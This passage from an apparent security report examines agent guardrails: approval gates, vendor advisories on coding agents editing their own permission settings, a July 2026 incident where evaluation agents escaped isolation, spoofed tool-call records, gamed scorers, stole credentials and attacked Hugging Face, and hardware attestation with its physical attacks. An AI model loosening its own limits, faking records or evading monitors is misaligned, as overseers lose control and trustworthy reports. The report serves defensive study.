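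On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Khan didn't write, the problem looks rarer. GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 requests that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, the combination that had caused the failures. But GPT-4o made 52 of those requests, and 9 of them included two or more consequential actions. Newer models may combine actions more or less often.

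Khan also found 13 public reports of related faults. None describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding, so there is no confirmed case of this in ordinary use.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must call before it acts. SoundGate holds an action until a person approves or rejects it, and it keeps blocking rejected actions. It also never releases the same action twice, and it blocks any further actions from a cancelled run. It enforces the person's decision but doesn't assess whether an action is harmful.

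When Khan routed the actions from the 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause. The frameworks still started the actions at the same moment, but SoundGate held each one. In a separate test on τ-bench tasks, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes after automatic approval, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

This works only if every tool checks with SoundGate before acting. If a developer forgets to connect one, its actions go ahead unchecked. Khan also tested a setup in which the kernel blocks all of a tool's network traffic except its connection to SoundGate. An unconnected tool then fails with an error that the developer is likely to notice. The network block doesn't cover file changes or messages between programs on the same machine, which need further restrictions. Khan built and tested those too, but only for Linux.

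## Security advisories and incident reports on agents changing their own limits

A gate like SoundGate helps only while its settings stay as the operator left them. Many coding agents keep their permissions in ordinary files, and much of their work is editing files. An agent that is allowed to edit its own permissions file can give itself new permissions.

Suppose the style guide in the repository example contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by adding a line to a settings file in the project folder. The edit deletes nothing and sends nothing out, so it looks like routine configuration work. Once the harness loads the changed file, it runs the agent's later commands without asking for approval. Auto mode has a default rule against such changes, but several products have had gaps in their protection against them.

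### Faults that vendors have confirmed

Planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can work as an agent in the VS Code editor, edit its own settings file and turn off user approval, as Willison recounts in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025). The vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. By November 2025, Copilot checked edits to sensitive files, including the project's settings. A check that asks the user for approval depends on the user's attention. The trade publication The Stack quotes GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, who hopes that better models will eventually need fewer confirmations but thinks people must monitor the agent carefully for now.

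Two advisories published that November describe fixes for bypasses of the check. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025; GHSA-pv7g-9595-vx6g) covers a flaw that let a hijacked agent edit a sensitive file without triggering the check. Copilot now validates the paths that the agent gives to its editing tools. Comparing the text of a path with a list of protected names isn't enough, because several different paths can lead to the same file. GitHub's companion advisory, which has the same title, describes a second fix that guards the creation of a sensitive file in the same way as a change to an existing one.

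Roo Code, a coding agent from another developer, protected the usual settings folder but not .code-workspace files, which can also hold settings. According to GitHub's *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (2025), this was a risk when the user had let the agent write files without approval. Version 3.26.0 fixed the fault.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, published in August 2026, describes a more recent fault that let an agent write outside the folder the user had opened if automatic approval of edits was on. Microsoft classifies the cause as missing authorisation, meaning the program didn't check whether it should allow an action. Users have to install version 1.132.1 to fix it. Microsoft doesn't mention permission settings, but limiting where an agent can write also protects any settings stored outside the project, such as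 the Codex file in the user's home folder.

CVE-2026-33068 let a repository loosen Claude Code's limits before the agent had done anything. According to the advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File*, Claude Code read the permission mode from a file in the repository before it decided whether to ask the user to trust that repository. A malicious project could therefore select a permissive mode and skip the trust prompt. To prevent this, the harness has to establish trust before it accepts any permission from the project. A stricter design would let project files add restrictions but never remove them. Anthropic delivered its fix through automatic updates, so only people who update by hand had to act.

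Even an agent that can't edit its own settings may be able to edit those of another agent on the same machine. Willison describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which planted instructions cause one coding agent to loosen a second agent's settings. The second agent can then do the same for the first. This attack can work even if each vendor has protected its own files correctly. Running the agents in separate containers or user accounts would prevent it, provided that neither agent can write to the other's settings. Willison draws a similar conclusion about running such agents in a locked-down container.

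These advisories are strong evidence that the flaws existed, because vendors confirmed them and released fixes. They don't show how common such flaws are or how often anyone has exploited them. Microsoft knew of no attacks exploiting its 2026 flaw when it published the advisory. Advisory counts are also a poor way to compare products, because a vendor that invites outsiders to look for flaws and publishes the results will have more advisories than one that does neither.

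### The July 2026 incident

The advisories mostly concern agents that an attacker has hijacked, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tampered with the systems around them with no attacker involved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and had isolated the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both limits, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

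Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that many agents had impossible tasks and had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving them. These agents looked for ways to alter the evidence because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI hadn't built that check.

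OpenAI published its own technical report, which also covers events on 19 July. The two investigations support the following distinctions:

| Target | Established | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Records of commands | At least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that didn't match what really ran, all apparently small tests | That agents rewrote the official record of earlier actions |
| Programs under test | Agents placed a doctored copy in a storage cache under a trusted name | That the evaluation ever ran the copy |
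| Scoring | Agents collected information about how the scorer worked | That they found a general way to make it accept cheating |
| Evaluation set-up | On 19 July, an agent replaced a control session and the program's connection points with its own | That this altered other agents' scores |
| Security monitoring | On 19 July, agents read credentials belonging to the monitoring tool's sensors | That they used them to disable monitoring |

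The false records are the most important finding for guardrails. Some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carries out tool calls. They could then appear to issue one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the command in the transcript should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and the command finished immediately.

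A classifier that reviewed the tool call before it reached the replaced part would have judged the wrong command. David and colleagues' proof assumes this failure cannot happen. The guardrail would have had a better chance of catching the deception earlier, because the steps that set it up were still visible in the transcript.

The 96 transcripts are about 7% of those examined, but this isn't a general rate of tampering, because the investigators studied only agents that had joined an unauthorised message board, out of tens of thousands launched. Within that group, the true figure is probably higher. The investigators relied on AI classifiers to search the transcripts, and these missed some cases that people later found. More careful deception would also have been harder to detect.

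OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This seems to conflict with Wijk and colleagues, who found false outputs in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both accounts could be right if the graders use a different record, or if OpenAI means that the logs faithfully recorded what a compromised system returned. The published accounts don't settle the question, and the investigators' remit didn't include checking OpenAI's report.

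Agents were less successful at erasing records. Some edited or deleted logs inside their containers, although they had realised that these weren't the official copies. Others tried to force a container reset, which would have removed recent entries from the transcript. The investigators had seen no successful reset by 13 July, but a reset would have removed some of the evidence that it had happened.

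In a summary that shares the investigation's title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a runtime guardrail is also automated.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and automated review that it uses in its products, and the main model was an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The incident therefore shows that agents can tamper in this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

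In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it tested. This suggests the missing guardrail would have helped, but a replay can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, or whether the reviewer would have received the real commands after agents had replaced part of the tool system.

### Putting settings and logs out of reach

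Having the operating system protect the settings file is a more general fix than checking for particular file names. An administrator's account owns the file, the agent runs under an ordinary account, and the kernel blocks that account from changing the file. This form of privilege separation also stops changes made through shell commands, scripts and other agents that use the same account, which a check in an editing tool would miss.

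The folder needs protection too, because a program that can write to a folder can often replace a file it isn't allowed to edit. The harness must also ignore looser versions of the settings anywhere the agent can write. These protections fail if the agent gains administrator rights. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of the machine beneath their container. After that, file ownership on that machine couldn't have stopped them, which is a reason to keep the most important settings on another machine.

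An administrator distributes organisation-managed settings centrally, and the harness applies them over anything in the user's or project's files. OpenAI's central file of sandbox limits for its own staff is an example. If a central rule had prohibited the permissive mode in the Claude Code case, the repository's request for it should have failed even though the trust question never appeared.

Network limits need the same treatment, because an agent may be able to change them. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new connections in OpenAI's cloud account, which potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since put network restrictions in gateways and independent firewalls, with controls meant to stop a workload from changing its own boundaries.

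*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping logs, and the scripts that grade an agent's work, in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. A separate service adds each entry to the log, and the agent has no permission to change or delete anything there. In July, agents could edit the logs in their containers, but the investigators never saw them alter the official copies afterwards.

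However, read-only storage also preserves false entries. To detect a command that differs from its description, the operator needs a second record, made where the action takes effect by a sensor the agent can't control. A comparison like guardscope's could then reveal false descriptions as well as missing actions.

People also have to act on what they find in the records. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the evaluation's network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

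### Credentials that lapse when the configuration changes

An operator can also make tampering less useful by tying the agent's credentials to its configuration. Such a system could work as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a service outside its reach computes a fingerprint of the approved settings and harness. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of them changes.
2. The service issues a temporary credential that is valid only with that fingerprint.
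3. Whenever the agent uses the credential, the service computes the fingerprint again and refuses the request if it no longer matches.

An agent that switched off its approval prompts would then lose its ability to push code or change a live system. It could still damage files it can reach without a credential. He and Yu's broker similarly refuses a change if the live system has altered since approval, but here the service would check the agent's own configuration.

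Checking at each use is important because a credential issued at the start could otherwise stay valid after the settings that justified it have changed. If the service checked the fingerprint only when renewing a 15-minute credential, an agent could act for almost 15 minutes after changing its settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally for deciding at each tool call what an agent may do, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the beginning.

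None of the advisories above reports a repair of this kind, so the case for it rests on its design, not on experience. It has two weak points. If the harness reports its own fingerprint, a tampered harness can report the old one, so something the agent can't alter has to take the fingerprint. The agent also must not be able to reach the key that signs the credentials. In July, OpenAI's agents stole such a key from the software store and issued themselves new administrator credentials, so the expiry of any single credential no longer mattered.

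### A gate on changes to the agent's own instructions

Some agents are supposed to change part of their configuration. In the repository example, the agent might learn that the tests need a particular option and record this in an instruction file for next time. Making every instruction file read-only would prevent that.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent propose new rules for itself, but an external gate decides whether to keep them. After a failure, the agent writes a rule meant to prevent it from happening again. The gate then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two cases that contain behaviour worth protecting. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the gate keeps the rule only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on at least one failure and lowers no measured score in any replayed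 case by 0.05 or more.

Suppose a new rule raises the score on a failed task from 0.40 to 0.60 but lowers the score for correct tool use on another task from 0.90 to 0.80. The gate rejects the rule, because a gain in one score can't make up for a loss in another. In the experiments, which covered 16 runs with four models, the gate rejected 383 proposals after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the original failure but made something else worse, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted them.

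The scores measure how well the agent does its tasks, not whether it stays within its limits, so a rule such as "don't ask before deleting temporary files" might improve every score. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate, and they put the gate, its test cases and its records where the agent's tools can't reach them. A proposed rule can influence the agent while the gate is still evaluating the rule. That may be acceptable for advice about running tests, but a proposal to widen permissions shouldn't take effect until someone has approved it.

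Small changes can also add up to a large one. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write permission, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. They call this "progressive envelope degradation" and recommend recording changes made during a run, because each step alone may not reveal the full loss of control.

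A gate that compares each change only with the previous version could therefore approve all three. Comparing the result with the operator's original configuration would show how much the changes loosened the limits in total. The tighten-only rule is simpler. Restrictions the agent adds take effect immediately, and any change that removes a restriction waits for a person's approval. Software can usually distinguish added restrictions from removed ones in a list of permissions, but a plain-language instruction such as "use the faster deployment route" may remove a safeguard without mentioning it.

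## Prototype tests of hardware proof that an operator ran the guardrail

File permissions and central settings can keep an agent from changing its guardrail, but an administrator, who usually works for the operator, can change both. An operator who wants faster or cheaper runs can skip the guardrail or swap in a weaker copy, and still tell customers that the guardrail checks every action.

Suppose the programmer in the repository example hires an outside firm whose agent does the tidying. The firm promises that a guardrail checks each deletion and push, but the tidied repository would look the same if no guardrail had run. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that lets an outsider check such a promise.

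### Who hosts the guardrail

A model's provider can run the guardrail itself so that the operator can't edit it. Anthropic's activation probe, for example, already runs on the company's own servers. But the provider receives only what passes through the model. It can check a proposed tool call, but the operator's harness executes the call, and a modified harness could carry out a different action or send back a false result.

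A guardrail on the operator's own machine can check much more, such as who owns a branch or what a script contains, and can stop an action just before it takes effect. However, the operator can change the guardrail at any time.

The owner of the data or service can also host a check. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary around business tools at which the data's owner sets the most any agent may do. Rules for a particular agent can only narrow that limit, which the paper proves under stated conditions. In the repository example, the shared server could refuse to let the agent delete any branch but its own.

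| Who hosts the guardrail | Can the operator change it? | What it can check | If the operator moves to an open model on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Only through options the provider offers | Text going into and out of the model | It no longer applies |
| Operator | Yes | Potentially everything on the operator's machine | It applies only if the operator installs it there too |
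| Owner of the data or service | No | Requests to that data or service | It still applies |

The openly released models in the last column are the hardest to guard. Anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware, where no provider receives the text and nobody else can require a guardrail. They can also retrain the model to refuse less. The data owner's check still works because the agent has to go through it, but it protects only that owner's data.

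In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of controls. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that 15 build on technology already in commercial production. But these count as ready only if the operator cooperates and users have limited resources, and none of the 20 was adequate against an operator with a state's resources. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

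### Trusted execution and remote attestation

Hardware can give an operator-hosted guardrail some of the protection of a provider-hosted one. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that runs code the rest of the machine cannot read or change.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one type of trusted execution environment works. A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines under a hypervisor, a control program that can read and alter all of them. AMD's chips encrypt a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and they detect attempts to tamper with that memory. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, so a trusted execution environment can't force an operator to keep a guardrail running. It can only prevent the operator from producing valid evidence that a guardrail ran when it didn't.

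That evidence comes from remote attestation, the signed statement of which code is running. When the program loads, the hardware or cloud platform computes a measurement of it, a hash like the fingerprint described earlier for an agent's settings. The platform signs the measurement with a key the operator doesn't have. Anyone who knows the genuine program's measurement can then check whether the signed one matches it.

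Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave is a separate virtual machine with no permanent storage and no direct connection to the internet. Nobody can log in to it, and even an administrator of the rented server that hosts it can't access the programs or data inside. AWS's own hypervisor isolates the enclave and signs the statements, so the user has to trust the hypervisor, whereas AMD's design assumes the hypervisor may be malicious.

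### From a question to a signed answer

The prototype produces and checks a proof as follows:

1. The operator puts the guardrail and its configuration inside a wrapper, a program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including tool calls. The wrapper's code is public.
2. The operator starts the wrapper in an enclave, and AWS computes its measurement, *m*.
3. The wrapper loads the operator's private agent, including its prompts. Because the agent isn't part of the measured program, its details stay secret and *m* stays the same when the operator edits a prompt.
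4. A user sends an input, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response, *r*.
5. The wrapper computes a hash of the input and response together, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). AWS then signs a document that contains *m* and *d*.
6. The user checks that AWS's signature is valid, that *m* matches the measurement of the public code, and that *d* matches the input sent and the response received.

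The proof depends on all three checks. The signature shows that the document came from AWS, and *m* shows which program requested it. Anyone can read that program's code and confirm that it hashes a response only after the guardrail has run. A matching *d* therefore means the guardrail ran on this response. If the operator ran the agent without the wrapper, the response would have no valid document. If the operator removed the guardrail from the wrapper, *m* would no longer match.

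AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* warns that an enclave started in debug mode produces measurements that are all zeros, which can't be used to verify the code. A user's checking software has to reject them.

Jin and colleagues applied the system to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a chatbot on Telegram. Inside the enclave, the agent could reach a model only through a local relay, which applied the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. Users could ask the bot for a proof at any time.

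In this chatbot version, the hash covered only the response, so the proof shows that the guardrail ran on an answer but not which question the answer was for. If a user asks whether an investment is safe, a dishonest operator could reply with a "yes" that the agent had given to a harmless question, and the proof would still be valid. The full design prevents this by including the input in the hash.

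### Tampering tests, delay and price

The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the response shown to the user 100 times. The checks detected every change. The measurement didn't match when the code was changed, the signature was invalid when the document was changed, and the hash was wrong when the response was changed.

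These results show that the researchers connected the parts correctly, but are weak evidence that the system would resist a determined attacker. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so a failure would have meant a programming error. In these tests, the researchers did not try to break into the enclave, find a fault in the wrapper or deceive the guardrail.

Each step took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave. The two guardrails in the tests were Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe text, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches.

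| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the response in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the response in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The percentages are rough because the times varied widely. Jin and colleagues report the 2.83 seconds as plus or minus 1.66, a spread twice the added delay they were measuring. They attribute the delay to encryption and to the relays that carry the enclave's network traffic.

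Producing a signed document added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took the user about 5. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot, but signing each of a coding agent's 200 tool calls would add about 20 seconds. One signature at the end would usually be enough, because the measured wrapper already determines whether each call goes through the guardrail. Both guardrails in the tests judged text, so there are no measurements for a guardrail that judges commands or file deletions.

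The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 over a 730-hour month. A small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. Most of this 18.5-fold difference comes from renting a larger machine. AWS charges nothing extra for enclaves, but it requires at least four virtual processors on most Intel and AMD servers and doesn't support enclaves on the small server's product line.

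The test server, an m5.xlarge, has four virtual processors and 16 GiB of memory, according to Vantage's *m5.xlarge*. It costs about 15% more than an ordinary server with the same number of processors and the same memory, which Holori's *AWS t3.xlarge Price* lists at $0.1664 an hour. The enclave has to hold the guardrail, its supporting software and a small operating system in memory, so an operator who would otherwise rent a smaller server would have to pay for a larger one. An operator who already rents a suitable server would pay little or nothing more.

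The overhead also leaves out the classifier, Llama Guard 3, which didn't run in the enclave. The wrapper sent text to it through an outside service, so the measurement covered only the code that called the classifier. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model. Moving the classifier into the enclave would remove this dependence but increase the overhead. Llama Guard 3 has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB in a common format, roughly all the memory of the server in the test.

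### What a valid proof leaves open

A guardrail can provably run and still make the wrong decision. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe text and wrongly flagged 11% of safe text. Loki missed 19% of false claims and flagged 39% of true ones. A user who took a valid proof to mean that an answer was safe would often be wrong, and the researchers say nobody should advertise a proof that way.

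The operator can also exploit those errors deliberately. The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can compute its measurement and confirm what it does, so the operator can practise on an identical copy in private. There, no harness would end the session after three denials, as Codex does. If the guardrail missed 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an operator who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding one that works. The operator could then use it on the real system and present a valid proof with the result.

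Keeping the guardrail secret would make it harder for an operator to practise getting past it, but users could no longer tell what a measurement stood for. An auditor could inspect a secret guardrail and publish its measurement, but users would then have to trust the auditor, which Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid. They suggest instead that users accept proofs only for open guardrails that have held up well in public testing. This would stop an operator from choosing a weak guardrail, though the operator could still practise getting past a good one.

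Faults in the wrapper are a separate problem. The private agent runs inside the enclave but isn't part of the measurement. If it can run arbitrary commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues propose letting the operator load only prompts, not executable code. This isn't enough for a coding agent, which writes and runs programs as part of its job. The designer would have to run those programs separately from the wrapper, much as Kairos confines its agent to a small virtual machine and keeps the monitor outside.

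Remote attestation in general has this limit. As Asad and colleagues put it, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a related point about agents in *AI Identity*. An agent's behaviour can differ even when the model and the input are the same, so a credential that establishes what the agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a newer design for agents on supercomputers that tries to attest behaviour instead. It checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it has permission to do, and it also looks for suspicious patterns across several agents. This is closer to what a customer wants to know. But the attestation is only as reliable as the limits and observations it is based on, so vague requests and unobserved actions are still problems.

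A proof also covers only the response it comes with. The outside firm in the repository example could run a guarded agent for customers who ask for proofs and an unguarded one for everything else. Proofs restrict the operator only if whoever controls something valuable refuses to act without one. The shared server, for example, could reject any push that didn't come from an enclave running the approved wrapper.

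AWS already sells part of this. Its key-management service can release a key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. This resembles the credentials tied to an agent's configuration described earlier, but here the platform computes the measurement, so a tampered harness can't supply an old one. The measurement doesn't cover settings that the wrapper loads later, so the wrapper has to protect those itself. Jin and colleagues didn't test this kind of arrangement.

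Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show mathematically that a computation ran correctly, without revealing its secret inputs or relying on special hardware. Jin and colleagues think these proofs require too much computation, so they accept having to trust AWS.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Trusted execution environments are designed mainly to resist attacks by software. In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat them. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed one such attack, TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that it uses a device attached to the server's memory to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. It can also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

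An operator who recovers the key that signs attestations can forge proof that a guardrail ran by signing an attestation that contains the guardrail's measurement. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a network on this kind of hardware, puts the cost of the equipment for the attack at about $1,000. According to the post, a forged Intel attestation with meaningless measurements passed verification at the highest trust level. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but an operator who owns the server already has that.

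Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. Asad and colleagues agree, and think the attacks confirm that this boundary is in the right place. Their threat model does not rely on the cloud company's software, but it does assume that the company will not attack its own chips. That assumption is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company, but much less reassuring when a suspected operator keeps the server in its own building.

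Software faults have led to forgeries too. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers combined flaws in the firmware of AMD's first chips of this type to extract the secret that their attestations depend on. Manufacturers can usually fix firmware with an update, but the weakness behind the 2025 attacks is in the chips' memory encryption. Sakurai argues in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that waiting for new hardware to fix it isn't realistic.

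The Proof-of-Guardrail prototype largely avoids this danger because the operator rents the server and never has physical access to it. Only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation, so an operator can't produce one from a machine at home. But the Ritual engineer points out that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's systems do, and doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access. AWS has little obvious reason to help a small operator fake a guardrail. Its attestation would be weaker evidence if the operator were AWS itself, or a government that could compel AWS to cooperate.

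For other hardware, Sakurai proposes a second proof of who manages the machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the user checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate. A forger who has extracted a key from a processor at home can't pass it off as the organisation's, because the chip maker's certificate links the key to that processor's identifier. In tests on Intel systems, this check took a little over 5 milliseconds.

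Sakurai's tests measured speed but not resistance to attack, and the design assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines. The certificate therefore helps only if the organisation that signs it is independent of the operator. A company that runs agents in its own data centre could certify its own servers and then attack them.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

A more ambitious proposal is to build the proof, and possibly the restriction, into the AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a design, called FlexHEG. A second processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, where it could inspect, encrypt or block everything going in and out. Both would be inside a sealed enclosure. If someone tried to open it, the device would wipe its secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip.

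Each update to the rules would need signatures from a set number of authorised parties, so the owner couldn't change them alone. The chip might also stop working unless it received an update every few months. The owner could always go back to a minimal set of rules agreed in advance, to keep the authorised parties from imposing ever stricter ones.

FlexHEG was a proposal for international agreements on AI, so most of its suggested rules concern training, such as a limit on the computing power used for one model, but some could affect guardrails. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips and under certain rules, which would bind operators even on their own premises. This wouldn't help with unencrypted models that people have already downloaded, or with the many existing chips that lack the second processor.

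A chip would also have even less context than the kernel for judging an agent's actions, because it only does a model's arithmetic. It would be better suited to proving that an approved classifier ran alongside the model than to deciding whether a deletion was acceptable.

The 2024 proposal mentioned an effort to build a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for under $5,000. The unit wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. A later version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), keeps key wiping in the design but makes disabling the chip optional. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, another later version, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider adding hardware to existing chips or changing only their firmware or software.

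By April 2026, the full design was still far from use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classes computing meters built into chips, including the FlexHEG version, as "requires R&D" and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Ansari also cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip companies to develop the hardware, plus another 4 years for the chips to become widespread enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware that reveals tampering, since no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

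The chip rules closest to becoming law have a narrower purpose. In November 2026, the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that would require exported AI chips, within a year of enactment, to have a security mechanism that helps reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them to another country. Periodic inspections could be enough to meet this requirement.

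The industry disagrees about whether even chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A customer could not learn from a chip's location which guardrail, if any, was running on it.

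## Cost and usage data: why operators weaken guardrails and what deters them

Most operators who want to weaken a guardrail don't need to attack any hardware, because the product has a setting for it. Anthropic has published figures on how far Claude Code users had loosened their checks by mid-2026, before auto mode became the default:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.
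- 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one that was nearly equivalent because it let the agent run any code in a programming language. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users, which would mean almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, or shares of the rule-writers, which would mean about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

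These figures are good evidence that approval prompts cause friction, especially since users approve 97% of them. For example, Vorwerck says engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving each step, but the company thought skipping the checks was too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode existed, one engineer had started building a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

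The figures are weak evidence of how much harm bypassing the checks causes. A user who bypasses them in a disposable container counts the same as one who does so on a laptop with access to a live database. The 62% includes both people who turned off every check and people who clicked once to stop a repeated question. The 25% counts sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic compared harm in flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode, but not in bypassed sessions. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

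### When removing a guardrail pays

A simple model helps to explain these choices. An operator removes a guardrail if:

G > C + p·F

Here G is the operator's gain from removing the guardrail, minus any damage the operator expects to suffer from its own agent. C is the cost of tampering, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Damage to other people affects the decision only through the penalty, so an operator may remove a guardrail that is worth keeping for everyone else.

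Suppose approval prompts take five minutes of a programmer's time on each of 220 working days. At $60 an hour, that costs $1,100 a year. Turning the prompts off takes about $1 of the programmer's time. If the employer has a 2% chance of noticing and would impose a $500 penalty, the total expected cost of turning them off is only $11. With the same chance of being noticed, the penalty would have to be about $55,000 for that cost to match the savings.

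Now suppose the outside firm in the repository example could gain $20,000 a year by running its agent without the attested guardrail. This includes the rent of a larger server, which was about $140 a month in the prototype described earlier. If its customers find out, it loses contracts worth $100,000. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Choice | Gain | Cost of tampering | Chance of detection | Penalty | Total expected cost | Does removal pay? |
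|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | $1,100 | $1 | 2% | $500 | $11 | Yes |
| Skip the attested guardrail when customers check every proof | $20,000 | $0 | 95% | $100,000 | $95,000 | No |
| Skip it when customers rarely check | $20,000 | $0 | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Forge the proofs on the firm's own server | $20,000 | $40,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |

In this example, attestation deters the firm only if customers check the proofs.

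In the model, operators care only about money and know the chance of detection. In practice, many people follow rules they could profitably break, and others break rules without working out the risk. So the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting what a particular operator will do.

### When one method serves many operators

The $40,000 cost of forging proofs assumes that the firm has to develop the method itself. If someone publishes or sells a method, each user pays only a share of the development cost:

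cost per operator = D/N + c

where D is the cost of developing the method, N the number of operators who share it, and c the cost of applying it once. Suppose development costs $39,000 and each operator needs $1,000 of equipment. With the same 10% chance of detection and $100,000 penalty, forging doesn't pay for one operator acting alone. It pays once five operators share the development cost, because the total expected cost for each is then $18,800, less than the $20,000 gain.

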